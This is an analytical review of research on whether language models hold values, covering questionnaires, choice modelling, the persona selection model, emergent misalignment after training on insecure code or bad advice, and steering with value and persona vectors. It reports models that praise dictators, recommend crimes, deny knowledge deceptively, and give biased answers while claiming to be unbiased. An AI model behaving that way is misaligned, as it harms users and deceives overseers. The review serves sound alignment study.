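A forced answer may express no real preference, so it makes sense that removing weak answers improved prediction. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some avoided choosing in nearly every dilemma, which left very few choices to rank their values from, so the low correlations could be mostly noise. They still show that some of the apparent values depended on making the model choose.

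Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its prompt before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices agree less with the ranking, and did so for every Claude model. If the ranking described how a model weighs its options, it should have been easy for that model to follow. But sixteen values may be too many to apply at once, since earlier researchers had more success with three.

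Questionnaires have also predicted behaviour poorly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values. The models then chose between courses of action, each expressing a different value, in 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between a model's values on the questionnaire and in its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took similar tests.

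The results of this comparison may depend more on the options than on the models. All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between their value profiles, and the average human profile correlated with theirs at 0.99. Perhaps actions that express benevolence are usually good advice in these situations and actions that express power are usually bad. A model could then pick the best advice each time whatever its own values were. Because the models' choices hardly differed, the test also couldn't show whether a model that scored higher for benevolence on the questionnaire would act more benevolently than the others.

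### Weights that predict choices

We can also infer a model's values from its choices, without asking it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, each with and without reasoning, choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how readily patients would keep taking them.

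Freedman and Toni fitted an equation to each model's choices on 400 problems:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, and each b is the weight the model seems to give that attribute. The constant b₀ allows for a general bias towards A or B. Suppose drug A beats drug B by one level on efficacy, B beats A by two levels on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal. With weights of 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety, and no general bias, the right-hand side is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. The model should therefore choose A about 38% of the time, mainly because B is safer.

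The equations predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. But when a model was asked which attribute had mattered most, its answer matched the equation only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni examined 314 cases in which the two disagreed. Removing the attribute identified by the equation changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. This suggests that the weights reflected something that affected the choices, and did so better than the models' own explanations.

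Freedman and Toni claim only a local tendency, and their results don't yet show that any model values safety. They fitted separate equations for drugs, policies and software, although safety was an attribute of both drugs and policies. They could have tested for a value by using the weight a model gave to safety in drugs to predict its choices between policies. Without such a test, a separate habit for each subject would explain the results as well as a stable value would.

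Two other papers found that measured values transferred poorly. *Virtue Semantics* (2025) used several methods to measure how much importance Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 models gave to different virtues. Even the most consistent model's scores did not closely match its choices in simple dilemmas where virtues conflicted. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), standard tests suggested that models gave a lot of weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment. When the same models played strategic games, their choices implied less concern for both.

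People's broad traits are also poor guides to single acts, a point familiar from the debate over character. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that asking people whether they intend to do a specific thing predicts their behaviour much better. In these studies, the best predictions of models' behaviour likewise came from asking them about the same entities that later appeared in the test.

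### Attributions that extend to new behaviour

If a model prefers one charity to another in a direct comparison, we can expect it to recommend that charity and perhaps to refuse less often when asked about it. A preference for one leisure activity can also predict which activity the model will tend to pick when asked to choose at random. Attributing these preferences to the model helps explain behaviour beyond the answers used to measure them, but they are preferences rather than values because they concern particular entities and activities.

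The best candidate for a value is a tendency to count serious harm against an option. It would explain why models refuse harmful requests, why their work gets worse when it would benefit a harmful cause, and why their estimates shift away from answers that would help one. It should also apply to harms that nobody has trained the models to recognise, so a test with unfamiliar harms could rule out that they respond only to wording.

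The claim that a model values saving as many lives as possible so far mostly restates its choices between outcomes. It correctly predicts that the model will choose to save 1,000 people over one, but it wrongly suggests that the model will write a better essay if doing so would save them. Similarly, the weight a model gives to safety when comparing drugs only summarises those comparisons until someone uses it to predict something else.

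Ackerman concludes that unintended preferences, such as ranking people from some countries above others, are probably not a safety concern. That conclusion is too broad, because the essays were used to test only whether such preferences affect the quality of a model's work. If they affect advice as strongly as preferences between charities do, a model could give an aid agency biased advice about where to send its money, even though it would write equally good grant proposals for every country.

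Honesty has had less direct testing. *Mind the Gap* included truthfulness among its 16 values, but its correlations describe each model's whole ranking, not how well the rank of truthfulness predicted truthful behaviour. The giraffe estimates are evidence against attributing a strong, general value of honesty to the Claude models that shifted their answers while claiming to be unbiased. Concern for good causes may have outweighed honesty in those cases, but the models would then be expected to be honest when less is at stake. Researchers could measure how much weight the invented assistant gives to falsehood in adverts and e-mails, use this to predict how much it will exaggerate in Thursday's press release, and compare the prediction with what it writes.

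## Explaining behaviour by training data and training history

Suppose a language model assistant writes a truthful press release, as we would expect if it valued honesty. Someone could still reply that its training made it do so, and that attributing the value to it therefore adds nothing to the explanation.

### The redundancy argument

This reply depends on an argument that would apply to anything a model writes:

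1. The training data, the rewards and the training procedure fix a model's weights.
2. The weights and the prompt fix what the model writes, apart from the random choice of tokens.
3. So the training and the prompt fix what the model writes, apart from that randomness.
4. Once some facts fix what a model writes, no other fact adds anything to the explanation.
5. So a value adds nothing to the explanation.

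The first two premises are true, provided that the training procedure includes the random initial weights. The fourth is false. If someone pushes over the first of ten dominoes, the push and the spacing determine that the tenth will fall, but the ninth still knocks it over. Similarly, training could lead a model to produce truthful text by giving it a value.

The fourth premise would also rule out human values. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it. Her genes, her upbringing and what she saw on the pavement may together have made this certain, and evolution may explain why people can learn honesty from their parents. We still say that she returned it because she values honesty. We wouldn't think her any less honest if we learned that her upbringing had made her certain to return the wallet, so the comparison with models holds even if people's choices are less fixed.

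The comparison shows that the argument would also rule out explaining the woman's behaviour by her character, but it does not show that models have values. Nobody has a record of everything that shaped the woman, so we have to predict her behaviour from her character, whereas developers have a model's training data. If they could use it to predict what an assistant will do, they might not need to mention its values.

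How a disposition arose is also a different question from what sustains it now. History explains how the British came to drive on the left, but they keep doing it because each driver expects the others to. Similarly, the assistant's training explains how it came to write truthfully, but once training is over, it affects the assistant's behaviour only through the weights. A second assistant with the same weights and a different history would behave in the same way, so in Yablo's terms the weights screen off the history. Someone who attributes a value to the assistant is describing what it is like now, and its history is evidence about that.

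### Weak and strong training accounts

"The assistant wrote 'shower-resistant' because of its training" is a weak training-based explanation. It would be just as true if the assistant had written "waterproof", so it doesn't predict which word the assistant would choose.

A strong explanation based on training predicts specific behaviour from specific data. For example, researchers predicted that models would do better on tasks whose answers are common in text.

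To replace the explanation "it values honesty", a strong account based on training would have to predict which lesson a model learns from its examples, how widely it applies that lesson, and which lesson it would have learned from different examples. A model trained on truthful adverts and e-mails that raters approved could learn to tell the truth, to copy the documents in the prompt, or to avoid falsehoods that raters can catch. All three lessons fit the training examples, but they may lead to different press releases when the prompt contains no documents.

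An explanation by training data would also have to predict the model's behaviour without attributing honesty to the model as a value. It can describe the training examples as honest, because that is a property of the text. But if it predicts a truthful press release on the grounds that the model has learned to count falsehood against a draft, it attributes the value to the model.

### The persona selection model

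Marks and colleagues propose an account of how training spreads, which they call the persona selection model:

1. A model that predicts text well has to predict what many different people would say, so pretraining teaches it to write many characters.
2. Any of these characters could supply the assistant's side of a conversation.
3. Each post-training example is evidence about which character the assistant is. If the example gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, training makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would reply *y* to *x*.
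4. The assistant's later behaviour depends largely on the traits of the character that post-training has selected and refined.

A story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before its post-training illustrates the first step. Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants.

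To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose that, before post-training, the assistant has a 98% probability of being a careful character and a 2% probability of being a malicious one. The careful character puts an unrequested security flaw in 1% of its programs, and the malicious one in 50%. By Bayes' rule, one training example with such a flaw raises the probability of the malicious character to just over 50%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would have supplied it, and the probabilities would not have changed. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat post-training as only this kind of updating, because post-trained models have some internal features that pretrained ones lack.

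The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from cases where we would mispredict a model's behaviour if we looked only at the replies it was rewarded for. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of anyone answering in German. In another, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

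All three authors work for Anthropic, which gives them access to models and internal results that outsiders lack, but also an interest in the idea that a developer can shape an assistant's character. They do discuss evidence that seems to conflict with their account. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, then answered that this was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That is possible, but if they can attribute any odd behaviour to a poor portrayal, the persona selection model becomes very hard to refute.

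### Whether the persona selection model replaces values

The persona selection model explains an assistant's behaviour by its training, but it relies on character traits such as honesty and malice. Someone using the model infers the assistant's character from the training examples and then predicts its behaviour from that character. If the model is right, "the assistant values honesty" and "training made the assistant truthful" are parts of the same explanation.

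Correlations in the training text might explain a model's behaviour without attributing a character to it. Perhaps people who sabotage code also tend to write hostile things, and the model has learned this correlation. But there would be an enormous number of such correlations, and "malicious" summarises what many of them have in common. Attributing a malicious character to the model is therefore a simpler explanation and easier to apply to new tasks. The character still isn't indispensable, because a different summary might predict the behaviour equally well.

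In some cases, training would explain behaviour that no character's values could. Marks and colleagues imagine a pretrained model that can write as two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. The model's developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as an Alice who lies. Or it might write as Alice until someone mentions the Olympics and then switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. In the second case, neither character values secrecy. The denials result from what the developers rewarded, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the values of whichever character is speaking.

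Marks and colleagues also found a preference that affects text outside the assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user said they would give it a dice problem if a coin landed heads and ask it to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the assistant's preferred task, whereas the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

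The comparison with the pretrained model shows that the effect came from later training. But to predict which side the coin would land on, the researchers had to know which tasks the assistant preferred.

### Bad conduct that spreads

In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley reported that teaching a model one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf 2026) reports that the team trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Misaligned answers made up 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how general the change was, because the eight questions were a selection.

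*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the misalignment seen after training on insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear in models trained on secure code, and it largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

Other researchers have since produced the effect in other ways. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using 5,400 examples for each subject. They then asked eight open questions 30 times each and had another model judge the replies. Between 17% and 35% of the replies were judged misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same subjects. Vetter and colleagues also cite studies in which the effect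 resulted from rewards that a model could earn without doing what its developers intended, for instance by cheating on a coding task.

The persona selection model explains why training a language model to write flawed code can lead to malicious behaviour in other settings, and why asking for the flawed code in the training prompts can prevent this. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, but someone who writes flawed code for a security course is just doing what was asked. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

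But this explanation might have fitted the opposite result too. Many programmers write insecure code because they are careless. If the models had only become worse programmers, someone could have said that training had selected a careless character. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict, before training, which kinds of misconduct a new set of examples would produce.

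The comparison with requested insecure code matters most here, because the code stays the same and only its apparent motive changes. Nadaf's results weaken this evidence. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the same kind of code with an educational purpose. If the rates differ at all, they reverse the original finding that the educational version produced less misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) likewise reports almost no broad misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, although training on bad medical advice produced a rate of about 21%.

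Differences of a few percentage points may reflect the scoring more than the model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same replies with different judges and cut-off rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Nadaf did find the original order in the first adjustment that training would make to the weights, where insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than educational code did for 69% of 75 prompts. But the difference was about 7% of the push that both produced, and ordinary chat data pushed the model slightly further than insecure code. The motive may therefore affect what a model learns, but its effect in this model was small.

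### Explanations without a malicious character

Training on almost anything unusual might erode what a model learned in post-training. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular opinions about art and beauty, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they trained it on toilet humour instead, the figure was 4.5%. Neither kind of text suggests a malicious author. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* also describes the effect as an erosion of safety training.

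Erosion could explain some of the weaker results, but it explains the strong ones less well. When Nadaf trained a model on a mixture of bad data from four subjects, 26.9% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. The harmless examples may have been closer to what the model already wrote, so training on them may have caused less erosion. A fairer comparison would use harmless examples that are as unusual for the model as the harmful ones.

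*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. After such training, models chose more extreme ratings when they answered questionnaires in character, and their answers varied more when they repeated a questionnaire as the same character. If this damage explained all the bad answers, it would be wrong to say the assistant had become malicious, because its character would be less stable than before. But the paper presents the damage as only one aspect of emergent misalignment.

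The changes that improve a model's performance on the narrow task may also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account and contrasts it with the inference account, in which the training data is evidence of what kind of author produced it. The two accounts make different predictions about spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. The inference account predicts more misalignment, because bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount of bad advice about medicine alone.

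The results slightly favour inference. On the measure Nadaf chose in advance, mixing four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than the separate subjects could explain, and the excess was about a tenth of the total effect. But one comparison reversed when the measure also included aligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% for four subjects and averaged 15.4% for single subjects, but this difference could have been due to chance.

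Nadaf's experiments also suggest that a disposition may depend on something more while it is forming than afterwards. Nadaf found directions inside the model, before any harmful training, that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking them after the same training removed only about a third of the misalignment. So an accurate account of how the conduct arose might still leave out much of what sustains it, although the later intervention may just have been weaker. Blocking the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that one can prevent the broader misalignment while still letting the model learn the advice.

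### Predicting the spread from the data

Vetter and colleagues came close to testing a strong training account. They found internal features that made models misaligned when used for steering, and searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or abuse, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces. If the subject matter of training text determined a model's behaviour, training on these documents should have made the models misaligned.

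Training on the documents themselves mostly didn't make models misaligned. GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the documents, and the researchers paired each with a suitable prompt, so that the document became the assistant's reply. After training on these pairs, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new prompts and replies, using the documents only as starting points. After training on 1,000 of these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and mostly stayed coherent. When the starting points were random documents, the rate was 4.0%.

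The subject matter therefore made a difference, but knowing it alone would have led to the wrong prediction about the human-written documents. Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the new pairs worked because of their question-and-answer form or because a model had written them. They suggest that such training may attach a character the model already knows to the role of the assistant. A web page pasted in as a reply might do this badly, since no character answers questions that way. This interpretation fits the persona selection model, but they offered it after seeing the result. The documents came from a public collection because the developers haven't disclosed what they trained these models on.

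Features of the data that have nothing to do with character can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Most of this effect was due to differences in reply length, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A strong training-based explanation would have to cover such effects, which the explanation that the model "became malicious" does not predict.

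The new training data alone is not enough to predict a model's behaviour either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training partly predicted which ones would get worse answers. So what a model learns from bad examples depends on its earlier training.

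None of these studies gives an account of training that accurately predicts the spread without mentioning characters. But they don't show that the models acquired lasting malicious values. A thoroughly malicious assistant would give harmful answers to far more than 6% of a broad set of questions. The persona selection model can allow for this if training made a malicious character more likely without making it the usual one. It would then be more accurate to say that the models sometimes answer as a malicious character would than to say that they value harm.

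### Where consistency comes from

If post-training selects a character, it should make a model's values more consistent. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested five small models before and after post-training. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes your food without asking. Each model gave a short answer choosing an action, then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the ones it valued most.

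Nair and Wang inferred each model's ranking of 301 values twice, once from short answers and once from long ones. A value ranked high in the short answers if the model tended to choose actions that supported it, and high in the long answers if arguments based on it tended to come early. The two rankings were only weakly correlated. Pretrained models were the least consistent, and post-training improved consistency modestly. Post-training also made the rankings from long answers more similar when a model wrote those answers again.

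The low correlations are hard to interpret because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. Someone might choose to confront the friend out of self-respect but begin with an argument about fairness because it is easier to explain. The improvement after post-training is more informative, since Nair and Wang used the same method before and after. But pretrained models are bad at following instructions. If a model ignores the request to put its most valued arguments first, their order is not evidence of its values, so some of the improvement may just be better instruction-following.

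*Do LLMs Have Values?* found a narrow range of values across 106 models and also attributes this consistency to post-training. But pretraining could also have produced it, because the models learned from much of the same text at that stage. The paper itself argues that ordinary post-training fails to overwrite some of a model's existing preferences.

The persona selection model predicts greater consistency after post-training, but so does a simpler explanation based on training. Raters may have approved similar opinions in short and long replies, and the language model may have learned each separately. Researchers could test between these explanations by post-training a model only on short answers that favour honesty over loyalty, then checking whether its long answers start to favour honesty too. Attributing to the model a value learned from the approved replies would predict that change,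 but a list of those replies would not.

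## Explaining behaviour by internal mechanisms

Training affects a finished assistant only through the weights it produces, so we can explain what the assistant does by describing what happens inside it, without mentioning its training history. Researchers who take this approach to values usually look for a value vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that separates responses expressing a value from responses that don't.

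The conclusion to draw from finding such a direction for honesty depends on what the direction does. If it makes the model less likely to choose options the model represents as false, researchers have reduced honesty to that direction. If it instead produces something like obedience to the prompt, that obedience replaces honesty as the explanation. If it changes only how the model talks about honesty, whether the model values honesty remains an open question.

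### How researchers find and test a value vector

Suppose a model's internal activity had only two dimensions, and researchers recorded it for six responses. Three responses express honesty, and their activity is at (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), with an average of (4, 2). The activity for the other three is at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), with an average of (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the value vector v = (3, 1).

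To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector while it runs:

new activity = old activity + α × v

The number α sets how strongly they steer. If a draft's activity is (1, 2) and α is 0.5, the new activity is (2.5, 2.5). We score how far a point lies along the direction by multiplying its coordinates by those of v and adding the results. Honest responses score 14 on average and the others score 4, so the halfway mark is 9. Steering moves the draft from 5 to 10, past that mark.

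Subtracting half of v from the draft gives (−0.5, 1.5), which scores 0. This operation, called ablation, removes the draft's component along v and leaves the rest of its activity unchanged. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) treats steering as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to change a choice, and ablation as a test of whether it is necessary. Showing that a value explains ordinary behaviour requires both kinds of evidence, because strong steering might produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

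Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector however researchers sort the responses. If they sorted them by whether the number of words was odd or even, the two averages would almost certainly differ a little, and that difference would be a vector too. So the existence of an "honesty vector" is not evidence that a model values honesty. Evidence for that has to come from what the vector does in cases that researchers did not use to find it, compared with what other vectors of the same length do.

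### Values expressed with and without instructions

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power, achievement and tradition but not honesty. Models answered 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, once without instructions and again with a prompt telling them to prioritise a certain value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300. This gave each value two vectors, one from the unprompted answers and one from the prompted ones.

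This comparison bears on the invented assistant, whose refusals might come from honesty or from the company's standing instruction. Han and colleagues found that the two vectors for the same value pointed partly in the same direction, so they subtracted the overlap to test the effect of each one alone. In two dimensions, if the unprompted vector is (3, 1) and the prompted vector is (2, 2), subtracting the overlap from the unprompted vector leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to the prompted vector.

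They then steered Qwen2.5-7B while it answered a questionnaire by rating how much it resembled various people, from 1 to 6. They used the strongest steering that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by fewer than five points. The table gives the change in questionnaire score, averaged over the ten values.

| Vector | Change in English | Average change over five languages |
|---|---|---|
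| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.74 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | +0.23 | +0.47 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.31 | +1.62 |

Removing the overlap between the two vectors eliminated most of the unprompted vector's effect, so on this questionnaire, spontaneous expression of a value depends largely on activity that an instruction also produces. The prompted vector kept much of its effect, which suggests that instructions also work through activity that spontaneous expression does not share.

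Part of this addition was the same for all ten values. When Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted vector from its prompted partner, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.476 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Pushing models along the average difference made them follow instructions more, including instructions unrelated to values. A model that seems to prize tradition when told to is therefore partly just following instructions, and to that extent the mechanism replaces the value as the explanation. Researchers could look for the same compliance direction in the invented assistant. If removing it led the assistant to write "waterproof", while removing the direction for honesty made no difference, the company's instruction would explain the assistant's behaviour better than honesty would.

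The vectors came from English answers but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they can't depend only on English words. The transfer was much less reliable in other models. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, a gentler push along the unprompted vectors raised scores by 0.80 in English but lowered them by 1.61 in Korean. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gentler push raised scores in all five languages, but the stronger one lowered them in Chinese and Korean.

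Han and colleagues also traced the vectors to value neurons, individual units whose output pushes the model's activity along those vectors. At every cut-off they used, more units served both the prompted and the unprompted vector than served only one. Multiplying the activity of the shared units by seven raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by an average of 1.44, compared with 0.86 for units specific to prompted values and 0.39 for units specific to unprompted ones. But an automated method found a recognisable value-related meaning in only 5% to 9% of the selected units. A unit-by-unit description would therefore contain thousands of items, most of them meaningless to a reader, whereas the vector summarises their joint effect.

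It is less clear that the vectors represent what the model values. In an example that Han and colleagues give for achievement, the answer that expresses the value advises someone who wants a higher salary to negotiate and seek promotion. The answer that doesn't express it responds to someone who wants to stop measuring their self-worth by productivity. Each answer gives its user the help they asked for. The vector may therefore partly represent ambition as a topic, and steering along it may make the model bring up ambition. A higher score on a questionnaire about ambitious people would not show whether the model values achievement or only tends to bring up ambition.

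Better evidence comes from a benchmark of text-based games in which a model chooses what its character does. The power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and the benevolence vector reduced both. The benchmark measures the model's choices, which Han and colleagues had not used to find the vectors. But a model would also choose to seek power if steering had turned it into a power-hungry character, so the result shows that the model can be pushed into acting on a value, but not that it does so by default.

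### From a concept to an attitude

A model can represent honesty without valuing it. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports a similar distinction. We can know that the concept of war is active in a system without knowing whether the system believes a war is happening or is trying to start one. Believing and wanting are attitudes, and Chalmers thinks existing methods of studying a model's internals give only limited insight into them.

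In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models connect abstract values to concrete events and decisions. They trained probes for ten values, including integrity, equality and curiosity, in six models with three to nine billion weights. The training text was abstract, such as a comment on how patriotism unites people from different backgrounds. The probes also identified the right value in descriptions of concrete events and in the reasoning behind decisions. For example, a description of children spending hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic is about curiosity, even if the word never appears.

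The researchers then used the probes' directions to steer the models. This changed whether models judged that an event involved the value, and which of two actions they chose, but not their judgements about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may act as stable anchors inside the model. A simpler explanation is that steering mostly changes close judgements, and the abstract test had few of them. The models already classed nearly every abstract description as clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas the researchers had removed such clear-cut cases from the other two tests.

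Of these results, the effect on decisions comes closest to a reduction. Researchers found a direction using general remarks about a value, and steering models with it made them more likely to choose the action that favours that value. We would expect this if the direction set how much the value counts. To complete the reduction, researchers would have to show that unsteered models use the same direction. If the integrity direction makes the invented assistant reject "waterproof", its strength just before the choice should predict the rejection, and ablating the direction should prevent the rejection.

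A direction in a model's activity that separates two kinds of text may at first reflect only which words they contain. Bianco and Shiller asked Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and told it to maximise its points, which equalled the number it chose. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring pain, and in others choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The model's activity distinguished the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly from the first stages of processing, but a simple count of the words in each prompt could also recover much of this distinction. The causal test is more informative, because steering along the difference between pleasure and pain shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3. The effect was largest at a later stage of the processing they examined.

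### Good and bad states with the words held constant

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment on valence (how good or bad a state is) in which the words could not explain the model's choice. They had Claude write short first-person passages depicting good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as dread and frustration. They then subtracted a model's average activity on the bad passages from its average on the good ones.

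An unsteered model then wrote descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Berg and Kaiser fed this text back to the model and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them when it processes later tokens. The text was the same in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through these stored results.

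The more positive the steering had been, the more OLMo-2-32B favoured the zone it had been reading about, and negative steering made it less likely to choose that zone. The effect reversed when the model was asked which zone to avoid. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects in five of the seven open-weight models they tested, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In those five, steering along contrasts such as indoors and outdoors or fast and slow had smaller effects than steering along valence.

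A hidden state changed the models' choice while every visible word stayed the same, so the finding concerns more than how models talk. It doesn't reduce a value to a mechanism, though. The models preferred one zone over another because researchers had induced that preference, whereas a value would make them weigh the same consideration in many choices. The result may reveal a mechanism through which values affect behaviour. An assistant that values honesty might mark a false draft as bad, and this mark might later lead it to avoid the draft. Researchers could check whether reading a false advert moves the invented assistant's activity towards the bad end of the valence direction when nobody is steering it.

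The mark also seems to belong to the zone rather than to the model's own experience of it. In another version, the text described visits by someone called Maya, and steering during her visits moved the model's choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during the model's own visits. Steering during Maya's visits also changed which zone the model expected a third person, Sam, to choose, although Sam had visited neither. If honesty works this way, an assistant's activity might represent a draft as bad without representing it as bad for the assistant.

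Berg and Kaiser traced the effect through four successive versions of OLMo-2-32B. It was nearly absent after pretraining and still small after the model had learned from example dialogues. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the preferred one. The direction for valence hardly changed, so the model could already represent good and bad. Preference training seems to have connected this representation to choice. The version trained on dialogues could answer questions, so an inability to answer them does not explain its small effect, though it might explain the weak effect in the pretrained model. These results come from one family of models.

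If the same is true of other models, a training account and a mechanistic account describe two stages of one process. Berg and Kaiser note that we also explain an animal's behaviour by how rewards taught it to seek some states and escape others, without concluding that those states don't matter to it.

In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to clear an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It cleared strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, random steering on about 7% and positive steering on 4–5%. On one of these turns, it also wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The model could see the text it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy words. But the example illustrates why researchers can't determine what a model values by asking it.

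### "Value" as expected success

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from that point on. A paper about a model's "value function" or "value axis" may therefore not be about honesty or benevolence.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" in this sense. They found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed at its task. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to stop and correct itself on mathematics problems, and steering towards low value had the opposite effect. Training the model to pick a certain word raised the value of that word once the model had written it, so the direction is related to preference. But raising an option's value in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often, and they interpret the direction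 as confidence rather than desirability. If the invented assistant were confident that a misleading advert would satisfy the manager, the advert could score high on this axis, however much the assistant valued honesty.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Researchers find persona vectors by the same subtraction, applied to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can extract one from just a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then monitor the trait, or suppress it by steering with a negative α. A persona vector for honesty would raise the same questions as a value vector, because a model might write as an honest character without counting falsehood against a draft.

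Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. They computed the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical and theatrical characters were at one end and the default assistant was near the other. The Assistant Axis is the average activity of the default assistant minus the average over the other roles, and it roughly matches this direction.

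According to the persona selection model, post-training selects a character that the language model could already write. The axis gives this some support. When Lu and colleagues pushed pretrained models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models wrote more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and less often about religious purposes.

The axis doesn't reduce any value to an internal mechanism. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant along it, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has departed from its usual character, and researchers need another way to find out what the new character values.

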